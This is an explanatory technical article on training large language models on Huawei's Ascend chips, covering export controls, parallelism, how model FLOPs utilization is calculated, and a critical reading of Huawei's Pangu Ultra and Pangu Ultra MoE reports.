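# Training frontier-scale language models on Huawei Ascend clusters

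## How large models are trained on a chip cluster, and how efficiency is measured

Ascend is the Chinese company Huawei's family of AI accelerators, chips that do the work Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) do in most AI data centres. Huawei calls them neural processing units (NPUs). Since 2021, Huawei researchers have published accounts of training the Pangu series of large language models on clusters of these chips, and in 2025 they reported using between 30% and a little over 50% of the hardware's theoretical speed. Press reports, especially about the developer DeepSeek, describe failed attempts to train on the same hardware. These accounts could both be true, because people use "trained on Ascend" for several quite different achievements, and a utilization percentage depends considerably on who calculates it.

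### The chips and the export controls

Training on Ascend matters mainly because of US export controls. The US government bars Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so Nvidia has made weaker versions for that market, such as the H800 and the H20. The supply of these is also uncertain. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, and Nvidia did not announce until July that it would get licences. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

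A developer that can train on Ascend no longer needs those licences, but it does need Huawei to make enough chips. The controls also limit Huawei's output, since they cover chipmaking equipment and stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for mainland Chinese firms. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, when about a million Nvidia GPUs legally reached China.

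Four generations of the chip come up often. The original Ascend 910 dates from 2019. Its peak speed is 256 trillion floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplications or additions, per second (256 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training.

The 910B followed in 2022, at 376 TFLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, from the same year, reaches 989.

The 910C, from 2024, doubles the 910B's figure to 752 TFLOP/s by putting two dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in one package. Huawei links hundreds of 910Cs over a fast internal network into machines it calls SuperPoDs.

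The 950 is the newest generation. Huawei announced it in September 2025 for release during 2026, with hardware support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP8), which the 910 chips lack.

Developers program all of these through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. CANN appeared twelve years after CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe it as buggy, badly documented and prone to crashes.

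### What a training step does

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper on data-centre networks, describes the training step that every run repeats. In the forward pass, the chips compute the model's predictions for a batch of text and measure the error. In the backward pass, they compute a gradient for each parameter, which measures how strongly and in which direction changing that parameter would change the error. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust every parameter slightly.

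No single chip can hold a large model during training. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), Huawei's first report on a model of this size, puts the storage for 200 billion parameters at around 750 gigabytes, and training needs several times that. A processor at the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore split the job across many chips. No chip can begin a step until the others have delivered their share of the previous one, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole job. If one chip fails, the job stops, because the operations through which chips pool their results do not tolerate failures, as *FFTrainer* (2025) points out.

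There are four main ways to split the job, and engineers usually combine them. The last column of the table below gives each method's share of network traffic in a two-trillion-parameter Huawei model that Liao and colleagues analysed.

| Parallelism | How the job divides | What the chips exchange | Share of traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Each group of chips has a full copy of the model and reads different text | Gradients, which all copies add together before the update | 1.3% |
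| Tensor | Several chips each hold a slice of every layer | Partial results, several times per layer | 52.9% |
| Pipeline | Each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers | Intermediate results, from one stage to the next | 0.1% |
| Expert | Different chips hold different sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens, on their way to the right experts and back | 1.5% |

Nearly all of the remaining 44% comes from sequence parallelism, which splits long texts across chips and is often used with tensor parallelism. The pattern also appears on Nvidia hardware, where *Rail-only* (2023), a study of GPT-style models, found that tensor parallelism accounted for more than 75% of the data transferred.

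This is why engineers keep tensor parallelism among chips with the fastest links. In the largest PanGu-α model, the eight chips in a server shared each layer. Each server held four of the model's 64 layers, so one complete copy of the model needed 16 servers. Sixteen copies trained at the same time on different text, using 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 chips in total.

Traffic volume doesn't reliably indicate lost time, though. Pipeline parallelism sends almost nothing over the network, but it creates bubbles, periods in which a chip has no work because an earlier or later stage has not finished. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's account of training a mixture-of-experts model on 2,048 H800s, reports about 2 seconds of bubble in a 20-second step. The shares in the table also depend on the hardware. Nvidia had cut the H800's links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply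 with export rules, so DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training. Expert traffic became the problem instead, so they limited each token to experts on at most four servers, but they still used up to 20 of each GPU's processing units for communication.

### Model FLOPs utilization

Developers sum up all this waiting in one percentage, model FLOPs utilization or MFU:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of one chip)

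The numerator is the amount of arithmetic the model requires, and the denominator is the amount the cluster would do if every chip always ran at its rated speed.

The usual approximation for FLOPs per token is 6 × the number of active parameters. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for 2 FLOPs. The backward pass takes 4 FLOPs per parameter because the chips need gradients for both a layer's parameters and its inputs. All parameters are active in a dense model, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its experts for each token, so the parameters in the other experts are not counted.

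The factor of 6 leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. These comparisons involve no parameters, and the computation they require per token grows with the length of the text. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) adds a term for them: 12 × layers × heads per layer × head size × text length in tokens. A head is one of the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer.

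As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model with 10 billion active parameters trains on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 400 TFLOP/s, and processes 2 million tokens per second. Training needs 6 × 10 billion = 60 billion FLOPs per token, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second. The cluster's peak is 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second, so MFU is 30%. At this rate, training on a trillion tokens takes a little under six days. If attention needs another 6 billion FLOPs per token and the developer counts them, MFU rises to 33%, but the training time stays the same.

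To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results in the forward pass and calculate them again in the backward pass. MFU does not count this recomputation because the model does not strictly require it, even though the chips do the arithmetic.

### How the counting moves the result

DeepSeek published two MFU figures for the same run, 43.73% and 38.94%. The higher figure includes attention between all pairs of tokens, while the lower one includes only the necessary half, because a token attends only to tokens before it. Both are valid, but comparing one company's full count with another's half count introduces a gap of about five points that comes only from the counting method.

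Attention's share of training FLOPs varies by model. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection omits attention from its MFU calculation because it made up about 2% of pre-training FLOPs. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which tests training software on very small models, reports shares of 18.8% for a model of half a billion parameters on Nvidia chips and 26.5% for one of 130 million on Ascend. The share also grows with context length. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained on contexts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000, and some of that fall must come from leaving attention out of the calculation.

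The choice of peak figure can change MFU even more. Nvidia advertises a "sparse" speed that applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zero. Ordinary training runs at the dense rate, which is half as high, so using the sparse figure as the peak halves the reported MFU. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) halves Nvidia's sparse figure for a rack of 72 GPUs, which works out to 2,500 TFLOP/s per chip.

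MFU also depends on which number format's peak throughput is used. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) uses the peak for the format in which the arithmetic is done. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in FP8, which Nvidia's chips of that generation process at twice the 16-bit rate, but calculated MFU against the 16-bit peak. Against the FP8 peak, its 43.73% MFU would be about 22%. Using the 16-bit peak is defensible as a measure of how much training the hardware delivers, but it favors DeepSeek in a comparison with the Ascend 910 chips, which have no FP8 mode.

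On Ascend, it is also unclear what counts as a chip. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports MFU on a SuperPoD of the 910C generation against a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s per chip. That is less than half of the 752 TFLOP/s that Blablová and Rahman list for a 910C, so "chip" here presumably means one of the 910C's two dies. MFU is the same under either definition if the chip count and the peak both follow it, but a reader who takes them from different documents can be off by a factor of two.

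### What MFU does not measure

MFU is measured relative to a chip's peak speed, so it does not show how fast the chip is in absolute terms. A 910B at 50% utilization delivers 188 TFLOP/s, less than the 247 TFLOP/s an H100 delivers at a mediocre 25%. A high MFU on Ascend is evidence of good engineering, but the cluster may still be slow or expensive for the work it does.

MFU also doesn't account for calendar time. Hagemann and colleagues measured an exceptionally high 70.5% on 64 GPUs over nine steps, but a real run lasts weeks and breaks down repeatedly. Reflection was unusually open about this difference in its report on Beam, which trained on 6,144 Nvidia GPUs for 21.9 days. MFU was 21% when all went well, but averaged 18% because the cluster took a median of 34 minutes after each restart to regain 90% of its normal speed. Only 77% of the calendar time went into steps that survived into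 the finished model, a share that engineers call goodput. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an effective MFU of about 14% over calendar time.

An outsider can check the 14% figure. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which needed about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 13% of what 6,144 chips could have done in 21.9 days at Reflection's stated peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip, close to the 14%. The same calculation works for any run whose developer publishes the token count, the number of chips and the duration.

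MFU also does not measure whether the model is good. A cluster can reach high utilization while training on poor data, or while making arithmetic errors that spoil the model without anyone noticing. Such errors are a practical risk for anyone moving to a new kind of chip. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers a family of models from the state-owned operator China Telecom, is partly about verifying that Ascend hardware gives the same numerical results as other platforms.

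### PanGu-α and PanGu-Σ

Large training runs on Ascend predate the current debate about them. In 2021, for PanGu-α, Zeng and colleagues trained a dense model of 207 billion parameters on Chinese text, using 2,048 Ascend 910s and MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to the PyTorch framework. Halfway through, they moved half of the chips to other experiments. Multiplying their step counts, batch sizes and sequence length gives about 409 billion tokens, but their table of how often each data source was repeated implies closer to 320 billion. Either total is small for a model of that size, and the team called its models under-trained.

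Two years later, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) scaled up to 1.085 trillion parameters with *PanGu-Σ*, this time a sparse model, using only 512 Ascend 910s. They trained it on 329 billion tokens in about 100 days. They estimated that the model would need more than 1,000 of these chips for its memory alone, so they moved the optimizer's data to the host computers' much slower memory.

PanGu-Σ showed that a trillion-parameter model could be trained on Ascend, but the training was very inefficient. Each token passes through a network about the size of a 13-billion-parameter dense model, and the cluster processed 69,905 tokens per second, which works out to a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of roughly 4%. At that speed, training on 329 billion tokens takes 54 days. The run took nearly twice as long, so interruptions or slower phases must account for the extra time.

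### Four meanings of "trained on Ascend"

Ren and colleagues initialised PanGu-Σ with the parameters of the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α, which was also trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. The figure of 329 billion training tokens for PanGu-Σ excludes this earlier training. Headlines rarely include such distinctions, and they combine four claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim is that a model was pre-trained from scratch on Ascend, meaning that the developer started from random parameters and ran the whole first phase of training on Huawei's chips. Liu and colleagues claim this for TeleChat3, whose models range from 105 billion to over a trillion parameters and which they describe as "trained end-to-end on Ascend NPU cluster". Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a 718-billion-parameter model of the same kind. The evidence is nearly always the developer's own account,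 because a model's finished parameters don't reliably show which chip produced them.

Post-training starts from an existing model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascend, including further training of the smaller V4-Flash on operations-research documents. Such a project needs the backward pass, optimizer and parallelism of a full run, so it tests the software, but usually for far less time. That gap is becoming less dependable. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam occupied about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, more GPU time than its pre-training, though around four in five of those GPUs were running inference to generate text for the model to learn from.

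Adapting a model for inference on Ascend means only that the finished model runs there. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) explains how to run DeepSeek's models on Ascend, though DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s. Unlike training, inference has no backward pass and no gradients to synchronise across thousands of chips, and one failed machine does not halt all the others. According to Blablová and Rahman, ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

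Some models are described only as trained on "domestic chips". Without the chip's name, readers can't look up its peak speed, so they can't check an MFU figure. The word "domestic" is also ambiguous. Blablová and Rahman relay a report that Spark 3.5, which iFLYTEK released in January 2024, was the first model trained entirely on domestic hardware. PanGu-α had run on Ascend three years earlier, so the report is wrong unless "domestic" excludes the original 910, which Huawei designed and TSMC manufactured. That stricter definition would also exclude many 910Bs, because TSMC is estimated to have made more than two million dies for them, which reached Huawei through shell companies after the controls took effect.

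## Pangu Ultra: a 135-billion-parameter dense model on 8,192 Ascend chips

In April 2025 Huawei's Pangu team published *Pangu Ultra* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on a dense language model with 135 billion parameters. The team reports pre-training it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of more than 50%. The reported pre-training used over twenty times as much computation as PanGu-α did in 2021. This is also the strongest kind of claim about training on Ascend, because the team describes starting from random parameters and doing both pre-training and post-training on the chips.

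### The model and the cluster

The design follows Meta's Llama 3, apart from two changes meant to keep training stable. The model has 94 layers and represents each token internally as 12,288 numbers. The published dimensions give about 134 billion parameters, which is consistent with the reported 135 billion.

The first 12 trillion tokens were general material, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Mathematics and code made up nearly two-thirds of the next 0.8 trillion. The last 0.4 trillion contained more instructions and worked answers. The team lengthened the sequences in steps, reaching 128,000 tokens by the end.

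The cluster had 1,024 servers, each with eight NPUs with 64 GB of memory apiece. Each NPU had a direct link to the other seven in its server. Links between servers carried 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second in each direction. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power, puts the links inside a 910B server at 392 gigabytes per second.

The team arranged the job to suit this gap. The eight chips in a server split every layer (tensor parallelism), eight servers formed a pipeline, and 128 such pipelines each trained a full copy of the model on different text, for a total of 8 × 8 × 128 = 8,192 chips. Each chip held about 2.1 billion parameters. At the usual 12 bytes per parameter, the optimizer's records would fill 25 of the chip's 64 GB, so the team used ZeRO, which divides the records among the 128 copies.

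Huawei trained Pangu Ultra with Megatron, Nvidia's open-source training library, and MindSpeed, Huawei's extension of it for Ascend. PanGu-α had used Huawei's own MindSpore. The change makes the result more relevant to other developers, because a team that already uses Megatron on Nvidia chips would have less code to rewrite to switch to Ascend.

### Shrinking the pipeline bubble

Each copy of the model divides its share of a batch into micro-batches and sends them through the eight pipeline stages one after another. The last stages wait for work at the start of a step, and the early ones run out of it at the end. With p stages and n micro-batches, the idle share of the time is:

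(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

Yin and colleagues report a bubble of 30.45% under this schedule. They do not give n, but for most of the run a batch contained 2,048 sequences, or 16 for each of the 128 copies. If every sequence is its own micro-batch, n is 16 and the formula gives 7 ÷ 23, or 30.4%.

Adding chips makes the problem worse. With 256 copies and the same batch, each copy would have only eight micro-batches and be idle 47% of the time. Engineers can enlarge the batch to compensate, but beyond some size, extra sequences add little to what the model learns from each update.

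The team used interleaving to shorten the wait. In an ordinary pipeline, each stage holds one block of about 12 consecutive layers. The team instead gave each stage six small pieces of about two layers, spread through the model, so every micro-batch passed through each server six times. The first micro-batch then reached the last server after about 14 layers of work instead of about 82. This cut the wait to a sixth and the idle share to 7 ÷ (7 + 6 × 16) = 6.8%, which matches the figure in the paper.

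Both percentages therefore seem to have been calculated with the formula rather than measured. The formula assumes that all stages take equally long, which is only roughly true, and the team mentions careful tuning to balance them. The bubble must also have been larger for the first 1.2 trillion tokens, when the batch had only 1,024 sequences. The same calculation gives 12.7% for that batch size.

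Cutting idle time from 30% to 7% should speed up training by about a third. With interleaving and load balancing, the team measured an MFU of about 43%. Most of the remaining inefficiency must have come from communication and memory access, because pipeline bubbles now took up only a small part of each step.

### Fused kernels

A kernel is a program that a chip runs as a single operation. Normally each kernel reads its inputs from the chip's main memory and writes its results back there, so a chain of small kernels spends much of its time moving data. Fusing several kernels into one avoids writing the intermediate results to main memory and reading them back.

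MC2, the most elaborate of the fused kernels, is used for tensor parallelism, where chips that share a layer have to gather inputs from each other before a matrix multiplication and combine their partial results afterwards. Ordinarily the multiplication and the communication happen one after the other. MC2 splits both into small pieces, so a chip can multiply one piece while it sends or receives another.

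Another kernel handles attention. The team packed several documents into each training sequence and did not want tokens to attend to tokens in other documents. The standard method builds a large grid for each sequence that marks which pairs of tokens may interact. Huawei's kernel instead uses the document boundaries and one fixed 2,048 × 2,048 template, which saves time and memory. The team also fused smaller operations, such as normalization and gradient accumulation.

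These kernels, together with some changes for long sequences, raised MFU from 43% to over 52%. Yin and colleagues call this a "9% relative improvement", but it is a gain of nine percentage points, or 21% in relative terms. They don't break the gain down by technique or say whether 52% is the run's average or its peak.

A test by CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, gives some independent support for the 52% MFU figure. Its engineers ran Llama 2 70B, a dense Meta model, on 9,216 Ascend 910B2 chips and measured an MFU of 43.1%, almost the same as Huawei's baseline. They used MindSpore and a batch of 32,768 sequences, 16 times Huawei's largest, which keeps pipeline bubbles small without interleaving. Since a Huawei customer reached 43%, it is plausible that Huawei's own kernel engineers gained another nine points.

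The model's shape also helped, because a dense model doesn't have to send tokens between experts, and its large matrices let the chips do a lot of arithmetic for each number they fetch. *Pangu Ultra MoE* explains that models with a larger hidden size use Ascend chips better because the chips have a lot of computing power relative to their memory and network bandwidth. Pangu Ultra's hidden size is 12,288, compared with 7,680 for Huawei's mixture-of-experts model.

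### Keeping 94 layers stable

Very deep models are prone to loss spikes, sudden jumps in prediction error that can permanently damage a model. The team attributed the spikes to unstable gradients and made two changes.

The first, depth-scaled sandwich normalization, concerns how layers add to each other's work. Each layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part computes a correction that the network adds to the 12,288 numbers for a token. Most current models normalize the numbers (rescale them to a standard size) before each part, but do not limit the size of the correction. Sandwich normalization, an older idea, rescales the correction as well. Huawei's version also makes the corrections smaller in deeper models:

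initial size of each correction = c ÷ √L

The corrections start at a scale of c ÷ √L, where L is the number of layers and c is 0.283 for attention and 0.432 for the feed-forward part. In a 94-layer model, these scales are about 0.03 and 0.045. If the corrections are roughly independent at the start, their variances add, so dividing by √L keeps the total variance the same at any depth. For L attention corrections, the total is L × (c ÷ √L)² = c². Training can change the scales, and in Pangu Ultra they grew more in the deeper layers.

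The second change, TinyInit, sets the standard deviation of the random starting parameters. A common choice is √(2 ÷ 5d), where d is the hidden size. For the matrices that write each correction, this is also divided by √L, where L is the number of layers. TinyInit uses √(1 ÷ 2dL) throughout. In Pangu Ultra, that is nearly nine times smaller than the common choice for most parameters, but about 12% larger for the matrices that write corrections.

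The team ran three comparisons to test these choices:

- It trained two 13-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens each. The one with conventional normalization had marked loss spikes, and the one with the new method did not. The new method also scored higher on all four evaluations, for example 0.693 against 0.675 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.
- A thin model with 94 layers but only 1.6 billion parameters still had some spikes with plain sandwich normalization. Adding the depth scaling removed them and lowered the loss.
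- After 102 billion tokens, TinyInit beat the conventional starting values on six of seven evaluations. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 0.473 to 0.502.

The experiments are sensible, but the team reports only one run per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The benefits also have little to do with Ascend, since loss spikes are common on Nvidia hardware too and both techniques would work on any chip.

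Yin and colleagues report no loss spikes during pre-training of the full model. This doesn't show that the cluster was reliable. After a failure, engineers restart the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimizer. A loss curve normally plots error against tokens or steps, so a day-long outage doesn't appear on it. If the restarted job repeats some steps, the new results replace the old ones. Engineers can also go back to a checkpoint when gradients look abnormal, before a spike develops.

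The paper does not report how many failures or restarts occurred, but the CTyun test shows how long a restart takes on a similar cluster. CTyun's engineers simulated five faults, from a crashed process to a failed network link, and the stages of each recovery added up to 12 to 28 minutes. A cluster with one 20-minute restart a day loses about 1% of its time, while ten such restarts raise the loss to 14%. Each restart also loses the work done since the last checkpoint.

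### How long the run took

Nor does the paper give start or end dates. A rough duration follows from the amount of computation and the speed of the cluster. Using the rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training took:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If each chip has a peak of 320 TFLOP/s, the cluster performs 8,192 × 320 × 10¹² × 0.52 ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at 52% MFU. At that rate, the run would take 7.8 million seconds, or 91 days.

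But 320 TFLOP/s is probably the wrong peak. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared the documentation of more than 20 servers and found that 320 TFLOP/s is the speed of the best version of the original Ascend 910 from 2019. That chip had at most 32 GB of memory, while each chip in Huawei's cluster had 64 GB. Yin and colleagues cite the Atlas 800T A2 server, which contained 910B2s with 64 GB each in CTyun's test.

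CSET lists three versions of the 910B with 64 GB (the 910B1, 910B2 and 910B3), with peaks from 313 to 400 TFLOP/s. The 910B2 is the most likely candidate. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives 376 TFLOP/s for a 910B with 24 cores, and CSET's formula gives the same result at the 910B2's clock speed.

Utilization also depends on which of the chip's units are counted in its peak. The 910B has matrix units for large multiplications and vector units for simpler operations, on separate cores, as *AscendFHE* (2026) explains for the 910B3. CSET found that Huawei counted only the matrix units in the original 910's peak but counts both kinds for the 910B. CTyun's engineers reported their result both ways, as 43.1% of the whole chip's peak and 45.9% of the matrix units' peak. The ratio between the two implies a matrix-only peak of about 353 TFLOP/s. If Huawei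 used the matrix-only peak for Pangu Ultra, its 52% would be 49% of the whole chip's peak.

The table shows how much the estimated duration depends on these choices. The last column uses the 43% baseline because the fused kernels may not have been ready for most of the run.

| Assumed peak (TFLOP/s) | What it corresponds to | Days at 52% MFU | Days at 43% MFU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 295 | 910B3, matrix units only | 98 | 119 |
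| 313 | 910B3 | 93 | 112 |
| 320 | Best original 910 | 91 | 110 |
| 353 | 910B2, matrix units only | 82 | 100 |
| 376 | 910B2 | 77 | 93 |
| 400 | 910B1 | 73 | 88 |

All of these durations are minimums that assume uninterrupted training. Attention adds about 7% to the FLOPs per token at the sequence length used for most of the run, so if Huawei counted attention in its MFU, each duration is about 7% too short. Interruptions have a larger effect. If only 77% of the calendar time produced useful progress, as when Reflection trained Beam on Nvidia chips, 77 days would become 100. Three to four months seems the best guess for the whole run.

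The dense model's paper does not give the throughput, chip version or peak speed, so an outsider cannot recalculate the 52%. Huawei could have resolved most of the uncertainty by reporting the number of tokens processed per second. *Pangu Ultra MoE*, published a month later, included throughput and named the 910B as its platform.

### How good the model is

The benchmark results are also evidence about the hardware, because high utilization does not rule out arithmetic errors. Yin and colleagues compare the base model, before post-training, with three others on 28 tests. By their scores, Pangu Ultra beats Llama 3.1 405B on 26 tests. It beats DeepSeek-V3 on 18, trails it on nine and ties on one.

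The team estimates that Pangu Ultra used 29% of the training computation of Llama 3.1 405B, which implies about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's model. Epoch AI lists 16,384 H100s for Meta's run. Their combined peak speed is about five times that of 8,192 Ascend 910B2s.

Some of the scores are hard to believe, though.

| Test | Subject | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
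| RACE-High | Reading comprehension | 56.8 | 51.3 | 97.0 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 86.0 | 89.0 | 61.0 |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 89.2 | 88.9 | 99.0 |
| C3 | Chinese reading comprehension | 79.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 52.8 | 64.4 | 63.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 49.0 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicting what code outputs | 59.9 | 69.8 | 61.5 |

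On RACE-High, a set of English exam questions for Chinese high-school students, Pangu Ultra scores 97.0 and the other three models score between 50.3 and 56.8. Better reading ability cannot explain the gap, because Pangu Ultra scores about 20 points below the weakest of the others on DROP, another reading test.

The most likely cause is a difference in testing method. An evaluator can show a base model lettered options and ask for the letter, or measure which option's full text the model assigns the highest probability. Strong models often score much higher with letters. If Huawei tested its own model with one method and the scores in the other columns came from the other, the comparison on that test is meaningless. A strict answer format could also explain the low score on DROP.

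Test questions in the training data are another possible cause. Huawei's team built question banks for the last phase of pre-training, and instruction data made up about a fifth of that phase. The paper describes no search for overlap with the benchmarks. But leaked questions would not lower the DROP score, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

Thirteen of Pangu Ultra's 28 scores are whole numbers, including 100.0 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Only nine of the other models' 84 scores are whole, about the one in ten expected by chance. Huawei may have tested its model on samples of 100 questions, which always give whole percentages. Such small samples would make the scores noisier, by a couple of points at 97%, but would not produce a lead of 40 points.

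The comparison is more credible without the 13 whole-number results. On the remaining 15 tests, Pangu Ultra leads DeepSeek-V3 on seven, trails on seven and ties on one, and it beats Llama 3.1 405B on 14. So the base model looks roughly as good as DeepSeek-V3, but it uses 135 billion parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion. One tradeoff Huawei made for its high MFU was an architecture that needs over three times as much arithmetic per token.

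The results after post-training are less strange. Pangu Ultra scores 80.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scores 74.2 against 71.5. It is within a point of R1 on the other four tests. The team averaged several attempts per question but reports no margins of error, so the scores show at most that the two models are about equal. If the scores are accurate, errors in the chips' arithmetic cannot have seriously harmed the model.

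Outsiders could not check them at the time because Huawei offered the model only to commercial customers. This matters more because of the later dispute over whether another Pangu model had been trained from scratch. In September 2025, Huawei promised to fully open-source its openPangu models. The large model it released on 15 October, announced in *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), was the 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, not the dense one.

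## Pangu Ultra MoE: a 718-billion-parameter model at 30% utilization

Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters but uses only 39 billion of them for each token. Huawei's Pangu team described the training in a May 2025 paper, *Pangu Ultra MoE*, when it already had a finished chat model, and Huawei released the weights that October. The team reported an MFU of 30.0% on about 6,000 Ascend 910Bs, compared with the 52% it had reported a month earlier for the dense Pangu Ultra.

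This kind of drop is normal for a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. But calculating MFU the usual way from the cluster's tokens per second, which the paper also reports, gives only about 15% to 22%, depending on the chip version and how attention is treated.

### The model and its layout

Most of the model's 61 layers contain 256 experts, each a small feed-forward network. A router picks eight of them for each token, and an additional shared expert processes every token. The team chose these numbers using trial models of about 20 billion parameters. At equal computation per token, models with 256 experts made smaller prediction errors than models with 64 or 128, but increasing the number to 512 reduced the errors only a little further. A shared expert also worked slightly better than a ninth routed one.

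Two other components resemble those of DeepSeek-V3. Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens. A multi-token prediction layer at the end trains the model to predict one token further ahead.

The eight chips in a server split the attention part of each layer, and 16 servers form a pipeline of 128 chips. Splitting each expert across chips would have produced matrices too small to compute efficiently, so the team kept each expert whole and grouped the servers at the same position in four pipelines. Each group of 32 chips holds all 256 experts of a layer, eight per chip.

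The paper gives the cluster size only as "6K". Pipelines come in groups of four, and each group uses 512 chips, so the number of chips must be a multiple of 512. The only multiple close to 6,000 is 6,144, which makes 48 pipelines.

### Why experts lower utilization

MFU counts the arithmetic for the 39 billion active parameters, but the cluster has to store and update all 718 billion. The memory this takes forces the engineers to spread the model over more chips.

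The experts also create traffic that a dense model doesn't have. After the router chooses eight experts for a token, the 7,680 numbers that represent the token must travel to the chips that hold those experts, and the results must come back. The backward pass repeats both trips for the gradients. Engineers call this exchange All-to-All, because any chip in the pool may have tokens for any other.

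By a rough calculation, sending one token to eight experts at two bytes per number transfers about 123 kilobytes. Four such transfers in each of about 60 layers add up to about 30 megabytes per token. At the reported training speed, and with three-quarters of the experts in other servers, each chip would have to send about 5 gigabytes per second over the slow links between servers. If these are the same 25-gigabyte-per-second links as in the dense model's cluster, the traffic would occupy them a fifth of the time even if they ran at full speed, and the chips would be idle during that time unless they had other work.

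The chip also runs many modest matrix multiplications, with sorting and copying in between, whereas a dense model needs a few very large ones. A pool processes about 32,800 tokens at once, and each token goes to eight of 256 experts, so an expert receives about 1,000 tokens on average.

Some experts also receive more tokens than others. The other chips in a pool have to wait for the busiest one, which can run out of memory if the load is very uneven.

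One remedy is to cap the number of tokens an expert accepts and drop the surplus, which then skips the layer. The team tested a cap of 1.5 times the average load. On the trial models, this raised the training loss by about 0.008 with 64 experts and 0.017 with 256. The full-size model dropped about 8% of its tokens, compared with 6% for the trial model. The team therefore processed every token, which improves the model but places more demand on the hardware.

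Another remedy is to penalize uneven routing in the training objective. A strong penalty balanced the load well but made the model worse at predicting text. Huawei used a version that measures balance over all the tokens in a pool of sequences instead of within each sequence. A sequence of computer code can then favour a few experts, as long as other sequences in the pool use different ones.

### Choosing the shape by simulation

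Before training the full model, the team wrote a simulator to find a model shape that would run fast on the 910B. The simulator predicts how long a batch will take, based on the timing of individual operations on the chip, memory access and network transfers, and accounts for work that can happen at the same time. The team defined about 10,000 shapes of around 700 billion parameters, varying the number of layers, the hidden size (how many numbers represent a token), the number of experts and other dimensions, and compared different ways of splitting each one across the chips.

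The team checked the simulator against two real runs. For the full model on about 6,000 chips, it predicted 15.49 seconds for a forward and backward pass that took 17.20 seconds, an error of 10%. For a six-layer test model on 128 chips, it predicted 3.03 seconds against a measured 3.40. Both predictions were too short because the simulator assumes perfectly even work and ideal overlap. This would matter little for ranking the candidates if the error were the same for all of them, but two tests are too few to show that, and some candidates differed by less than 10%. The team also ran the full-model test after choosing the shape, so only the smaller test could have guided the decision.

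The eight fastest candidates had 61 to 70 layers and hidden sizes from 6,144 to 7,680. The winner had 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,680.

As with the dense model, a large width suits the 910B. Widening a layer increases the arithmetic in its matrices faster than the data the chips have to exchange, so the chips spend more of their time computing. The paper also recommends dimensions that are multiples of 256, because the 910B's matrix unit multiplies 16-by-16 blocks of numbers. Both 7,680 and 7,168 are multiples of 256, so this doesn't explain the choice of 7,680.

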